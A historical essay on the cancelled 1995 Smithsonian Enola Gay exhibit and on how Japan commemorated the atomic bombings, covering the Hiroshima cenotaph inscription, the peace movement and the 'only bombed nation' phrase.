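In January 1994, lead curator Michael Neufeld and his colleagues finished the exhibit's script, the full plan for its layout, labels, photographs and objects. They called it "The Crossroads," with a subtitle indicating that it would cover the last months of the war to the start of the Cold War. The script had 302 pages of text and 257 of graphics, in five units. *War Stories at Air and Space* (1994), the Air Force Magazine article that started the public dispute, describes the planned route through the gallery.

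Visitors would enter the unit "A Fight to the Finish" beneath a hanging Ohka, a Japanese bomb steered by a suicide pilot. The unit covered the fighting of spring and summer 1945, the firebombing of Japanese cities and life at home in both countries. It quoted a Japanese pilot's description of kamikaze pilots as "youths, their bodies overflowing with life," which newspapers later presented as the curators' opinion.

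The casing of a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki stood at the center of the second unit, "The Decision to Drop the Bomb." Under the heading "Historical Controversies," the curators set out the questions that historians had been debating since the 1960s: whether the demand for unconditional surrender had prolonged the war, how much the Soviet Union mattered to the decision, and whether an invasion was inevitable without the bomb. On the number of lives at stake, they wrote that postwar estimates of half a million deaths were probably too high, but that "many tens of thousands of dead were a real possibility."

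"Delivering the Bomb" was the largest section and held the fuselage, the casing of a Hiroshima-type bomb, and a videotape about the mission. Even Air Force Magazine said the curators had treated the unit that flew the atomic missions "extensively and with respect."

From there visitors would walk into "Ground Zero," which the curators called the "emotional center" of the exhibit. They planned to change the lighting abruptly from "well-lit and airy to gloomy and oppressive." The first object visitors saw would be a wristwatch from Hiroshima that had stopped when the bomb exploded. Further on, they would find a schoolgirl's lunch box containing carbonized peas and rice, a wooden clog belonging to a girl whose body was never found, photographs of burned survivors, and the testimony of hibakusha. The last and shortest unit, "The Legacy of Hiroshima and Nagasaki," would cover the nuclear arms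 race under labels such as "More Bombs and Bigger Bombs."

"Ground Zero" fills only 21 of the 124 pages in the compact version of the text indexed in Lehigh University's online archive *The Enola Gay Controversy*, compared with 34 for the decision to drop the bomb and 39 for the mission. The section relied more on objects and photographs, which visitors are likely to remember longer than labels.

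Two sentences in the first unit became notorious. The curators wrote that for most Americans the Pacific war was fundamentally different from the war against Germany and Italy, and that "it was a war of vengeance." For most Japanese, they wrote, it was "a war to defend their unique culture against Western imperialism." The curators had opened the same label with Japan's occupation of Manchuria and invasion of China. They attributed "naked aggression and extreme brutality" to Japanese expansion, and mentioned the massacre at Nanking and experiments on human victims before turning to Pearl Harbor.

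In context, the second sentence was an account of what Japanese people had believed. Stanley Goldberg, a historian of science who had advised the curators, argued in *The Debacle of the Enola Gay Exhibit* (1995) that it needed only "a little refining" to make this clear. But "vengeance" was a poor one-word summary of why Americans fought, and the curators should have changed it without a national outcry. They rewrote the passage in May, and the result was better history. In the new version, Americans fought "to defeat a vicious aggressor" and also to punish Japan for Pearl Harbor and its treatment of prisoners, while for the Japanese a war of conquest "had become a battle to save their nation from destruction."

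### Five old men and a magazine

The first opponents of the exhibit were B-29 veterans, led by a group who called themselves "five old men." They wanted the Smithsonian to display the plane proudly or give it to a museum that would. Their petition had 5,000 signatures by August 1993, 8,000 by the following spring, and almost 25,000 by the summer of 1995.

One of the five, Burr Bennett, wrote to Air Force Magazine, the journal of the Air Force Association, whose members include active and retired Air Force personnel. The magazine's editor was not impressed at first. *The Smithsonian and the Enola Gay* (Correll, 2004) reproduces his note from the time: "the Air & Space Museum isn't quite as guilty as it's said to be." Then Harwit, who had heard that the association might help pay for the exhibit, telephoned its director, Monroe Hatch, and sent him the planning document.

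The document changed John Correll's mind. The curators had written in it that neither the bomb nor an invasion was "probably needed to end the Pacific war," though they added that this was more obvious in hindsight. Hatch replied that they were treating Japan and the United States as moral equals. The association did not object to every doubt about the bomb. Its magazine had reported more than once that Hap Arnold, the wartime commander of the Army Air Forces and the association's founder, thought the United States could have won without it.

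On February 7, 1994, the museum's advisory board met to discuss the finished script. Its ten members included two Air Force historians as well as Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin, leading critics of Stimson's account of the bombing. According to Goldberg, all of them criticized details but agreed that the script accurately reflected the latest research. Richard Hallion, one of the Air Force historians, called it "a most impressive piece of work." Two months later he joined the association's criticism and listed five faults. Sherwin, in contrast to the association, thought the treatment of the plane was too celebratory and objected that the crew had shown "no remorse."

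Correll's articles appeared in April, after the association had sent longer versions to journalists. He also produced a content analysis for congressional staff, and it did the museum more harm than any argument about Truman. He found 49 photographs of Japanese casualties and three of American ones. The exhibit's text referred to Japanese atrocities four times, and the longest reference was 16 lines.

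Harwit told the press that the accusations were "simply not true," but in an April 16 memo to his staff he admitted that he had read the script for accuracy and not for balance. After rereading it, he wrote that "much of the criticism that has been levied against us is understandable." The curators showed terrible pictures from Hiroshima and Nagasaki without first showing what Japanese forces had done in China and in their prison camps. He appointed an internal review panel, known as the Tiger Team, which also found too little about Japanese aggression before the war. One member wrote that without a lifetime of experience he would have left the exhibit thinking Americans were "bloodthirsty, racist killers." The association obtained Harwit's memo and circulated it, and he never recovered from the contrast with his public denial.

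### The rewriting

The second draft, finished on May 31, had a new title, "The Last Act: The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II." The curators added a photograph of a kneeling Australian airman about to be beheaded, and they began to cut "Ground Zero." Air Force Magazine's *The Three Doctors and the Enola Gay* (1994) gives the association's counts for that unit:

| In "Ground Zero" | January | May | August |
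|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of human suffering | 49 | 37 | 27 |
| Photographs featuring women, children or religious objects | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| Objects on display | 26 | 24 | 18 |
| Objects related to women, children or religion | 13 | 12 | 8 |

The curators changed much less in their account of earlier events. In the May script, they gave Japanese military activity before 1945 less than one page out of 295, according to Air Force Magazine's *Revisionism Gone Wrong* (2004).

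In June, Neufeld told the advisers that they should regard the script as "a finished product, minor wording changes aside," while the museum was telling the public that its work was still in progress. Although the American Legion's leaders had already condemned the plan, the museum also turned to the Legion, a veterans' organization with 3.1 million members, hoping that the much smaller Air Force Association would have to defer to it.

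By August the dispute had reached Congress and most of the country's newspapers. Twenty-four members of Congress complained that the exhibit portrayed Japan "more as an innocent victim than a ruthless aggressor." Paul Tibbets, who had flown the *Enola Gay* to Hiroshima, wanted the museum to show the plane alone, as a "peace keeper." Harwit replied that the plane was in the Smithsonian's collection only because it had dropped the bomb, so leaving out the bombing would make no sense.

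The August draft was a more serious revision. It now had 26 photographs of Japanese casualties and 14 of American ones. The curators dropped the "Historical Controversies" heading but kept much of the material under it. They also promised a new opening section on the Pacific war, subtitled "An American Perspective." Correll asked what perspective the rest of the exhibit had, and the Smithsonian withdrew the subtitle.

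On September 23, 1994, the Senate unanimously passed, by voice vote, a resolution introduced by Nancy Kassebaum of Kansas that called the script "revisionist and offensive to many World War II veterans." A sense-of-the-Senate resolution has no legal force, but that week Congress had also added a provision drafted by Senator Slade Gorton to a spending bill. It stated that Congress "expects" the exhibit to recognize the plane's contribution to ending the war early and to "the saving of both American and Japanese lives." Congress was now telling a museum to present as fact the saved-lives argument that Stimson had made in a magazine as a private citizen.

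The museum had by then agreed to go through the script line by line with the Legion. In October the curators cut the unit on the arms race from twelve pages of text to one page and a graph, according to the website On Camouflaged Wings. In December they drafted the promised opening section. It would have added 4,000 square feet to the exhibit, though a Navy fighter plane would have taken up most of that space.

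Historians now protested as well. Goldberg had resigned from the advisory board in September. On November 16, a group of 48 historians and other scholars wrote to Michael Heyman, the new head of the Smithsonian, warning that further concessions would lead to "intellectual corruption." Peace activists had visited Harwit two months earlier, and he had asked them, with some exasperation, why they had not come before. "You are too late," he said, according to one of them.

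### The last change and the cancellation

In the text they negotiated with the Legion, the curators put the expected American casualties of an invasion at 229,000 and added that the total "conceivably could have risen to as many as a million." Bernstein persuaded Harwit that even 229,000 was much too high. On January 9, 1995, Harwit told the Legion that he was replacing it with 63,000, a figure for the Kyushu landing from Admiral Leahy's diary. Heyman had promised that the museum would make no more changes without consultation.

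Goldberg found it fittingly ironic that the exhibit "foundered over a disagreement about events that had never happened." The figure gave the Legion a strong grievance, but the agreement was already failing. Five days before Harwit's letter, the Legion's national commander had recommended that it actively oppose the exhibit. Republicans had won control of Congress in November, and several of them had made the Smithsonian an issue. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, saw the outcry as a rejection of the "cultural elite" by Americans tired of being told they should be ashamed of their country.

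On January 18, the Legion demanded that the museum cancel the exhibit, and the Air Force Association did the same two days later. On January 24, 81 members of the House called for Harwit's resignation. That week the museum's curators drafted an open letter, now held by Lehigh University, arguing that cancellation would "stifle the free expression of differing viewpoints." They never sent it, apparently because Harwit did not want them to.

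On January 30 Heyman cancelled the exhibit and announced a simple display of the plane. He said the Smithsonian had made "a basic error" in combining a historical treatment of the bomb with the anniversary, because veterans and their families "were not looking for analysis." Neither side accepted this explanation. Correll insisted that history and commemoration could mix and that the trouble was bad history. Many historians thought Heyman had given in to Congress and was looking for a respectable reason. Harwit resigned on May 2, saying that nothing less would satisfy the critics. He later revealed in a book that Heyman had forced him out.

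### Who was right about the script?

The critics were right in their main charge, that the curators showed Japanese suffering at length and Japanese aggression briefly. The counts come from an opponent of the exhibit, but Harwit and his Tiger Team read the same script and reached much the same conclusion. When Harwit defended it in public, he listed the subjects it covered: the massacre at Nanking, the abuse of prisoners, slave labor, and experiments on people. The script did include them all, but only in a few lines. A veteran of the Pacific could fill in the rest, but many of the museum's visitors were children and teenagers who knew almost nothing about the war, as an article in the Los Angeles Times (1994) pointed out.

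The photographs are weaker evidence of bias than the text. An exhibit about Hiroshima will naturally show more Japanese dead than American, just as one about Pearl Harbor would show more American dead. The script was unbalanced because it had so little about the people Japan had killed. Correll himself suggested that the curators could correct this by adding material on Japan's conduct instead of removing material on the United States.

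But the association wanted more than balance. *The Smithsonian and the Enola Gay*, the Air Force Association's later set of answers to common questions, lists five impressions that the exhibit must not leave with visitors. Four concern the two countries' roles in the war, for example that the Japanese were its victims or that Americans were "ruthless invaders." The fifth is that the United States acted "dishonestly, dishonorably, or immorally" in deciding to use the bomb. A visitor could learn everything about Nanking and still conclude that killing tens of thousands of civilians in Hiroshima was immoral, and curators could prevent this only by leaving out the evidence for it.

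The exhibit's defenders mainly charged that political pressure had removed documented history, and this is also true. Nobody disputed that the lunch box was real or that an arms race had followed the war. The Legion opposed displaying the objects from Hiroshima because they would create sympathy for the Japanese. Crouch regretted losing them and said that telling the story "from 30,000 feet" was not "an honest telling." Sherwin concluded more broadly that even after the Cold War, American history "remains a hostage to politics."

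The script's defenders claimed too much when they presented it as simply what the documents showed. Neufeld told colleagues in April 1994 that the traditional justification, in which Truman could only drop the bomb or invade, was "no longer tenable." He was right that Truman had other options. But the curators went further in the planning document, writing that probably neither the bomb nor an invasion had been needed. Many historians accepted something close to this in 1990 but later moved away from it, so the curators were about to exhibit a judgment that soon looked less secure.

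Much of the anger came from a disagreement about what counts as evidence. A reporter read Grayford Payne an early proposal for the exhibit. Payne had spent more than three years in Japanese prison camps. His commandant had posted an order to shoot all prisoners as soon as an American soldier landed in Japan, and Payne believed that the bomb had saved his life. He thought the curators seemed to value the Japanese dead above the American prisoners. Goldberg answered that a prisoner could give excellent evidence about the camps but could not have known what Japan's leaders would do without the bomb. That is correct, and it applies equally to Paul Fussell's relief at not having to invade. But it does not answer Payne's other question of whose deaths the museum thought worth showing, which archives cannot settle.

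Richard Kohn, a former chief historian of the Air Force, criticized every side in his 1996 essay "History at Risk," which WETA relies on for much of the story. The script's advisers had praised its scholarship, but its tone could strike visitors as "moralizing" and as an attack on American "honor, decency, and moral integrity." The Air Force Association took offense at the script's questions as well as its answers. Historians complained that the revised script was "mere propaganda," and when they lamented the cancellation, Heyman asked where they had been while the public was attacking the museum. Heyman had once defended the Smithsonian's independence from "political direction," before a congressman told him that there would be no money "if we have controversies like this."

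Kohn's distribution of blame is convincing, though the faults had unequal effects. By the end of 1994 the curators had corrected much of the script's imbalance, but the threat to the Smithsonian's budget made another draft pointless.

### The reaction in Japan

Officials in Hiroshima and Nagasaki had their own worries about the exhibit from the beginning, because their museums were to lend the objects for "Ground Zero." Harwit and Crouch went to Hiroshima in April 1993 and promised a "powerful exhibition of the catastrophic effects of the bombing." Many Japanese disliked the idea of displaying the plane at all. Japanese representatives urged the curators to use the exhibit to call for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and Harwit said the curators flatly refused.

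The museum kept Hiroshima and Nagasaki informed about the exhibit. Its staff had the May script translated and sent it to the two cities by courier, asking for a quick reply. When a congressman published meeting minutes that recorded this, critics took it as proof that the Smithsonian cared more about Japanese feelings than about American veterans. Museums normally consult their lenders, but consulting the two cities looked bad given the museum's reluctance to work with the Air Force Association.

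Each cut that pleased the veterans caused trouble in Japan. In the autumn of 1994, officials at the Hiroshima museum were reportedly considering withholding the objects because the new version did "not reflect the feelings of the people of Hiroshima." A Smithsonian official complained that the veterans wanted the exhibit to stop when the bomb bay doors opened, and the Japanese wanted it to begin there. The Japanese then proposed sending a delegation to Washington. Harwit and Heyman agreed that a visit would be a political disaster but did not dare write this down because every document seemed to reach the Air Force Association.

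The cancellation dismayed the mayors of both cities. Six weeks later the mayor of Nagasaki, Hitoshi Motoshima, told foreign correspondents in Tokyo that the Holocaust and the atomic bombings were the twentieth century's two greatest crimes against humanity. Air Force Magazine's *Japan's Struggle With History* quotes this as evidence of how Japanese leaders avoided their own country's record. Motoshima was a poor example of that habit, because in 1988 he had said publicly that Emperor Hirohito bore some responsibility for the war, and a right-wing extremist shot him for it. In the same years, the bomb museums in both cities were having their own arguments about how much of Japan's aggression to show.

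### What visitors saw instead

The replacement exhibit opened on June 28, 1995. It contained 53 feet of the fuselage, a propeller, the tail, two engines, newspaper headlines from August 1945, and videos about the restoration and the crew. When a reporter asked Heyman why it did not show the devastation of Hiroshima, he said he had decided "to leave it more to the imagination."

Heyman had promised to let the plane and its crew "speak for themselves," but the museum added its own account of why the war ended. According to the wall text, the bombs "led to the immediate surrender of Japan" and made an invasion unnecessary, which would have brought "very heavy casualties" among Americans, Allied troops and Japanese. The text also described it as "thought highly unlikely" that Japan would have surrendered unconditionally without an invasion. The exhibit no longer included the curators' questions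 about the Soviet attack, the emperor and the surrender terms, and it presented one disputed answer as background information.

Visitors liked the display. Air Force Magazine's *The Activists and the Enola Gay* (1995) reports 97,525 visitors by the end of July and favorable remarks on more than nine in ten comment cards. Nobody can know what those visitors would have thought of "The Crossroads." Almost four million people had seen the display by the time it closed in May 1998, a record for a special exhibition at the museum. One group of protesters shouted "We repent. We regret," and others poured blood and ashes on the fuselage.

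In December 2003 the Smithsonian displayed the whole aircraft at the museum's new branch near Dulles Airport, with the same kind of short label as the other aircraft there. The label calls the B-29 the "most sophisticated propeller-driven bomber of World War II." It identifies the plane's manufacturer and exact model, the B-29-45-MO, and records that the plane bombed Hiroshima and flew weather reconnaissance on the day of the Nagasaki attack, but it does not give a death toll.

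The five questions that make up a frame show how far the museum moved in ten years:

| | "The Crossroads," January 1994 | "The Last Act," end of 1994 | Display, 1995 to 1998 | Label from 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose deaths count? | Mostly those of Japanese civilians | Japanese civilians and American servicemen | Those an invasion would have caused | None mentioned |
| When does the story start? | In 1945, after a few lines on the 1930s | With a section on the earlier Pacific war | With the plane and its mission | With the design of the B-29 |
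| Who acted? | American leaders, who had several motives | American leaders, in a war that Japan began | The crew | The aircraft |
| What would otherwise have happened? | Perhaps an early surrender, perhaps an invasion | Probably an invasion with heavy casualties | An invasion | Not mentioned |
| What follows from it? | Nuclear weapons endanger everyone | The bomb ended a terrible war at a terrible price | The mission saved lives | The B-29 was an advanced machine |

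The last row is an interpretation, since the curators always said that visitors should draw their own conclusions. "The Last Act" comes closest to letting them do so. In its final months it included Japan's aggression, the American dead and some of the objects from Hiroshima, and a visitor could have left believing that Truman was right or that he was wrong. By then almost nobody was still defending it, because veterans objected to what remained of the first script and historians objected to what was missing.

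The 2003 label started a smaller version of the same dispute. A committee of scholars, veterans and activists led by Peter Kuznick, a historian at American University, petitioned the museum for more context. Kuznick feared that an uncritical display would help the Bush administration make nuclear weapons easier to use. David Nasaw, another historian, said that no museum would display a slave ship "solely as a model of technological advancement." The museum changed nothing. The Air Force Association saw "no particular reason to avoid stating the death toll at Hiroshima," but only if the label also stated that 17 million people had died at the hands of the Japanese empire, that Japan was not ready to end the war until the bombs fell, and that an invasion would have caused more casualties than there were deaths in the two bombings.

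## The Hiroshima cenotaph and the idea of Japan as the only bombed nation

The Smithsonian's 2003 label names the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima but gives no death toll. The city's main monument to the victims, the cenotaph in Peace Memorial Park, holds a register of the dead in a stone chest under an arch. Children who had lost their parents to the bomb unveiled the cenotaph on August 6, 1952, the first anniversary of the bombing after the American occupation ended. The register at first contained 57,902 names. The inscription on the chest asks the souls to rest in peace, "for we shall not repeat the evil," in the official English translation. It does not say who killed them, and the Japanese original does not include the word "we."

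### A promise without a subject

Word for word, the Japanese is roughly "Please sleep peacefully, because will not repeat the mistake." Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence when the listener can infer it, and Japanese verbs do not change to show whether "I," "you" or "they" is meant. In a promise, the missing subject is normally the speaker, but an inscription has no obvious speaker, so readers must decide who is promising. They must also decide what the mistake was, because *ayamachi* can mean anything from a slip to a grave wrong, and here it could refer to the bombing, the war or both.

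The mayor, Shinzo Hamai, wanted words that were both a prayer and a vow. Tadayoshi Saika, a professor of English literature who had survived the bombing with his family, wrote them. According to *Original writings for inscription on A-bomb cenotaph are found* (Kobayashi, 2010), Saika's first English version ended "For to repeat the fault we shall cease." He consulted American academics before settling on the present wording. The English needed a subject, and Saika used "we" in both versions.

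That November Radhabinod Pal visited the cenotaph. Pal, an Indian judge at the Tokyo war crimes trial, had found all the Japanese defendants not guilty. Kwon (2023), in *Rethinking “Peace” of Hiroshima*, quotes his objection. Pal took "we" to mean the Japanese, who had not dropped the bomb, and thought the promise should come from those who had. If the "wrong" was the war, he added, Japan was not responsible for that either, because Western countries had sown its seeds by trying to conquer the East. According to Fukushima (1995), in *The Cenotaph for the A-bomb Victims*, many survivors sympathized with him, since they had been unable to express their bitterness under the occupation.

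Saika replied within days that the people of Hiroshima were making the promise as citizens of the world, and that anyone who pointed at the guilty party had no right to speak before the dead. When a visiting American professor told him that only the United States was to blame, Saika answered that "Japan was at fault, too," as Haruo Aoki, then a student at the university, recalled in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Who created the inscription on the Cenotaph?* (2007). But he also wrote in a city newsletter that the bombing of Hiroshima was the greatest evil of the twentieth century. Hamai, the mayor, saw the inscription as a vow never to wage war, and he hoped that everyone who bowed there would accept a share of the responsibility and apologize to the victims, according to Mizukawa's *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*, which draws on his memoir.

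Pal had a point about the wording, since people can only promise not to repeat something they have done. His historical argument was much weaker, because Western colonialism does not explain away Japan's invasion of China. Others suggested alternatives to the inscription. The novelist Yoshie Hotta proposed "we shall not allow anyone to repeat the evil," which ordinary people could promise without confessing to anything. The physicist Mitsuo Taketani wanted to tell the dead, "Don't sleep; scream out in your graves."

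The dispute returned in 1970, when a group demanded that the city replace the cenotaph with a Japanese-style monument that would not tarnish national pride. Mayor Setsuo Yamada refused, saying that the subject of the inscription was all humanity. In 1983 the city put up a sign beside the cenotaph calling the inscription a pledge "for all people" not to repeat "the wrong called war." But in 2005 a young right-wing man damaged the word for "wrong" on the stone.

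The "all humanity" of the official reading includes the Chinese and Koreans whom Japan had attacked or ruled, and it is hard to see what they should apologize for in Hiroshima. When everyone shares the blame, nobody has to say much about either Truman's decision or Japan's war. Kwon, a South Korean scholar, thinks that the silence about Japan's war depends on the silence about Truman's decision, because anyone who holds the United States responsible will soon have to discuss why the two countries were at war. The inscription can support a franker reading. In the Embassy of Japan's *Message from Ambassador (Regarding Hiroshima's Atomic Bomb Memorial Cenotaph)* (2026), the ambassador accepts that the subject is all humanity but would prefer to read the promise as one never to repeat "wars of aggression."

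### From the surrender broadcast to a city of peace

As early as August 15, 1945, Hirohito linked Japan's suffering to the fate of humanity. He told his people in a radio broadcast that the enemy had used "a new and most cruel bomb," and that fighting on would lead to the destruction of the nation and also to the "total extinction of human civilization." Listeners could therefore think of the surrender as something Japan was doing for the world. He did not apologize for the war, which he said he had declared to preserve Japan and stabilize East Asia. Two days later, in a message to the armed forces, he gave the Soviet attack as a reason for surrendering and did not mention the bomb.

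"Peace" quickly became a fashionable word in Japanese politics, but Hiroshima's officials had more practical worries. In December 1945 the mayor spoke of rebuilding a "city for production and trade." The national government had 215 war-damaged cities to deal with and expected each to raise its own money. In a 1946 poll by the local chamber of commerce, half of respondents named cost as the biggest obstacle to reconstruction.

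To get special help, Hiroshima had to show that it was different from cities destroyed by ordinary bombs. In July 1947, five months after Stimson's article, Mayor Hamai argued that the world was watching Hiroshima and that the damage there had helped end the war, which made the city a monument to the return of peace. He was using the central claim of the American account to win money for reconstruction.

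A parliamentary official from Hiroshima drafted the Hiroshima Peace Memorial City Construction Law, the occupation authorities approved it, and both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it unanimously in May 1949, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *What laws and frameworks supported Hiroshima's reconstruction?* The law took effect on August 6, after a local referendum. Its first article stated that Hiroshima would be a "peace memorial city" symbolizing the "sincere pursuit of genuine and lasting peace." The City of Hiroshima's *Hiroshima Peace Memorial City Construction Law* credits the law with making reconstruction a national project and bringing in more subsidies.

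Kwon emphasizes the money, and the documents support this. But Hamai was himself a survivor, and he may have meant what he said even though he needed funds. More important for national memory, the law gave the deaths in one city an official meaning. The City of Hiroshima's *Peace Declaration* (1949) called working for peace the only way to "repay the victims" for "the sacrifice of their lives," but most of them had been going to work or school, not sacrificing themselves.

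### Tange's park and the yearly declaration

The architect Kenzo Tange won the competition to design the park, on the site of a district where 2,600 people had lived. He placed the museum, the cenotaph and the ruin now called the A-Bomb Dome on one straight line, so that a visitor facing the cenotaph sees the Dome through its arch. In 1942 he had won a competition with a similar plan, for a monument to the Greater East Asia Co-Prosperity Sphere, Japan's name for its wartime empire. That design, which was never built, was for a vast ceremonial ground near Mount Fuji, with a long central axis leading to a monument in an ancient Japanese style. The resemblance undermines the idea that Hiroshima made a completely new start in 1945, though it does not make the peace park a disguised monument to empire, since architects often reuse a good layout.

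The city first considered a cenotaph by the Japanese American sculptor Isamu Noguchi but rejected it, apparently because he was American. Tange then designed the present arch, which resembles an ancient Japanese house, to shelter the souls of the dead from the rain.

He had considered the Dome more important than the city's leaders did. It was the shell of an exhibition hall for local industry, and in 1951 Hamai said it was not worth spending money on. Some survivors could not bear to look at it. In 1960 schoolchildren began a campaign to save the Dome, handing out leaflets with an extract from the diary of Hiroko Kajiyama, a girl who had died of leukemia at 16. She had written that only the Dome would convey the horror of the bomb forever. The city council voted to preserve it in 1966, and over 1.3 million people gave money, according to the City of Hiroshima's *Path to Peace Memorial City*.

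Each August 6 the mayor reads a Peace Declaration in the park. In the first, in 1947, Hamai asked people to sweep away "the horror and sin of war," and General Douglas MacArthur, who was running the occupation, sent a message to the ceremony. The occupation authorities had the 1950 ceremony cancelled because of the Korean War, but in 1951 an aircraft from a nearby American base dropped a wreath. The early declarations opposed war in general but did not demand the abolition of atomic bombs. No mayor called for an agreement to ban the production and use of nuclear weapons until 1958, and none criticized nuclear deterrence until 1968, by which time Hiroshima had a national movement behind it.

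### The Lucky Dragon and the movement

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Radioactive ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat about 160 kilometers away. Its 23 crew members came home sick two weeks later, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. By then inspectors had found radioactive tuna in Japanese markets.

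Most Japanese had never been to Hiroshima, and until 1952 censorship had kept them from learning much about what had happened there, but everyone ate fish. *Victimhood in the national psyche* (2001), a Japan Times review of a book by the historian James Orr, quotes his conclusion that the incident allowed all Japanese "to experience hibakusha victimhood as their own." A petition against hydrogen bombs that began in Suginami, a residential part of Tokyo, spread across the country. In a population of about 90 million, it collected more than 22 million signatures according to the City of Hiroshima, or 30 million according to Orr.

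Kaoru Yasui, who led the Suginami campaign, wanted everyone to be able to sign the petition, so he left out the question of why the United States had bombed Hiroshima. Orr called the campaign "self-indulgently silent on Japan's agency in the war." That is harsh on people who were worried about their food, and a petition that large could hardly have included a statement on war guilt. The campaign also drew attention away from the people of Rongelap Atoll, who lived closer to the explosion and suffered burns and radiation sickness from the same fallout.

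The campaign gave survivors a chance to speak publicly. On August 6, 1955, Hiroshima hosted the first World Conference against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs, where survivors spoke alongside Kuboyama's widow. At the second conference, in Nagasaki in 1956, survivors founded Nihon Hidankyo, the national confederation of their organizations.

The unity did not last. The conference organizers' opposition to the security treaty with the United States drove away many conservatives and moderate socialists, who set up their own organization in 1961. That year the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, and the movement's Communists and Socialists disagreed over whether to oppose every country's bombs. Koichiro Ueda, a leading Communist, called the Soviet weapons a "protective wall for peace." The two parties split openly at the 1963 conference in Hiroshima, and in 1965 the Socialists founded a rival council.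 The survivors' organization in Hiroshima also split, and the city still has two survivors' organizations with the same name.

### Nagasaki and the bomb as a sacrifice

Takashi Nagai, the best-known early interpreter of the Nagasaki bombing, gave it a religious meaning. The bomb exploded over Urakami, the center of Japanese Catholicism, and killed about 8,500 of its 12,000 parishioners. Nagai, a Catholic radiologist already dying of leukemia, lost his wife. In November 1945, at a mass for the dead beside the ruined cathedral, he pointed out that the crew had set out to bomb another city, diverted to Nagasaki because of clouds, and missed their intended target there. He took this as evidence that God had chosen Urakami as a pure offering to atone for the sins of all nations in the war, and he told the mourners to give thanks.

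Nagai's most unusual answer to the five questions that make up a frame was his answer to "Who acted?" The inscription on the Hiroshima cenotaph leaves out the subject, but Nagai named God. In his view, the American crew and the Japanese generals hardly mattered. His interpretation comforted people whose neighbors had sometimes told them that the bomb was a punishment for their foreign religion. It also suited both governments. The philosopher Shinji Takahashi later argued that it relieved Japan's leaders of responsibility for the war and the Americans of responsibility for the bomb.

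The occupation authorities were more cautious about Nagai than this suggests. They delayed his book *The Bells of Nagasaki* and allowed it to appear in 1949 only with an appendix on Japanese troops' massacre of civilians in Manila. The book became a bestseller, and the contrast between angry Hiroshima and praying Nagasaki became a cliché in Japan. Many Catholics felt free to reject Nagai's interpretation after February 1981, when Pope John Paul II said in Hiroshima that war is the work of man.

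### How the Japanese people became victims

Japan's victim narrative of the war centers on what Japanese people suffered rather than on what Japan did. The historian James Orr, in *The Victim as Hero*, traces it to cooperation between Japanese leaders and the Americans. Even before the surrender, American propagandists encouraged Japanese people to see themselves as victims of their own military. The occupation authorities continued this because it made the country easier to govern. They taught that militarists had seized control of the state and deceived the people, and that the emperor was a victim too. Japanese politicians who had held office during the war readily agreed.

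Orr's most surprising claim is that the political left did as much as the right to spread the idea. Progressive teachers and peace activists wanted people to distrust the state, so they portrayed the public as innocent and betrayed by its rulers. In the 1960s and 1970s, interest groups used the same language to seek compensation. Landlords who had lost land in the occupation's reforms and settlers driven out of the former colonies presented themselves as victims who had served the nation. So did the hibakusha, who had the best claim but, in Orr's account, received the least generous help.

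Orr found that both left and right in Japan often acknowledged the suffering of other Asians, and that arguments over school textbooks made people more aware of Japanese aggression. The Japan Times calls him overly charitable for thinking that conservatives did not use victimhood to escape responsibility. His evidence is consistent with both views, since a Japanese person could sincerely grieve for the Chinese dead as fellow victims of the militarists without asking who had served in the army or who had cheered when it took Nanking.

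### "The only bombed nation"

The cenotaph's official subject is all humanity, but Japanese politicians more often describe the bombings as something that happened to Japan, which they call *yuiitsu no hibakukoku*, the only bombed nation. Kwon searched parliamentary minutes, newspapers and official declarations for the phrase. The earliest uses he found date from around 1955, after the *Lucky Dragon* incident.

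| Where Kwon looked | How often the phrase appeared |
|---|---|
| The Diet | 70 times in 1981, from parties of both left and right |
| Anti-nuclear declarations by local governments | None of 3 in the late 1950s, 91 of 179 in the 1980s, 22 of 44 in the 1990s |
| *Asahi Shimbun*, a national newspaper | 3 times in 1967, 6 in 1975, 19 in 1985, with a peak in 1995 |
| Hiroshima's Peace Declarations, 1947 to 2015 | 10 of 68, the first in 1978 |
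| Nagasaki's Peace Declarations | 3, the first in 1987 |

Scholars had usually explained the phrase "only bombed nation" by saying that those who coined it did not know the dead included many Koreans, as well as American prisoners of war. Kwon rejects that explanation because the phrase spread after Korean survivors had become well known. He thinks people used it to keep the bombing a Japanese experience just when Koreans were making this difficult. He also thinks its use rose sharply again in the 1990s with the end of the Cold War and fears about North Korea's nuclear program.

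The first part of the argument is convincing. Speakers who know about the Korean dead and still say "only" are choosing a national story. Kwon's own numbers give less support to the second part. About half of the local declarations contained the phrase in both the 1980s and the 1990s. The *Asahi* count peaked in 1995, eleven years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Even the earlier jump in the newspaper's count may partly reflect its database, which covers the full text of articles only from the mid-1980s.

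Of 17 local governments in Hiroshima Prefecture with anti-nuclear declarations, only one called Japan the only bombed nation, while eight wrote of "the first A-bombed prefecture in the world." Towns elsewhere that had never been atom-bombed could use the phrase "only bombed nation" to claim the experience as part of Japan. In 1989 Hirakata, a city near Osaka, decided to remove a similar phrase from its declaration because Koreans and Chinese had also died in the bombings, but very few others did the same.

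Politicians and newspapers also used the phrase to punish dissent. In June 2007 the defense minister, Fumio Kyuma, who represented Nagasaki in the Diet, said that the bomb had ended the war and that it "could not have been helped." An American politician could have said much the same without controversy, but Japanese newspapers, survivors and parties from left to right condemned Kyuma, many asking how a minister of the only bombed nation could say such a thing. He resigned within days. Hirohito had received letters of protest after using nearly the same words in 1975.

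### What the universal message achieved

Saika once asked his students how anyone could achieve lasting peace "with an attitude of blame." His critics reasonably answer that one can name a perpetrator without hating him. But his approach helped Hiroshima stay consistent in opposing nuclear weapons. While Communists were defending Soviet bombs, survivors could sit in front of the cenotaph to protest against any country's. Four survivors did so in 1957 over a planned British test. Since 1973 survivors and other citizens have held such sit-ins against tests by any country, and the philosopher Ichiro Moritaki had joined more than 500 by 1990. The city has sent a protest after every reported nuclear test since 1968.

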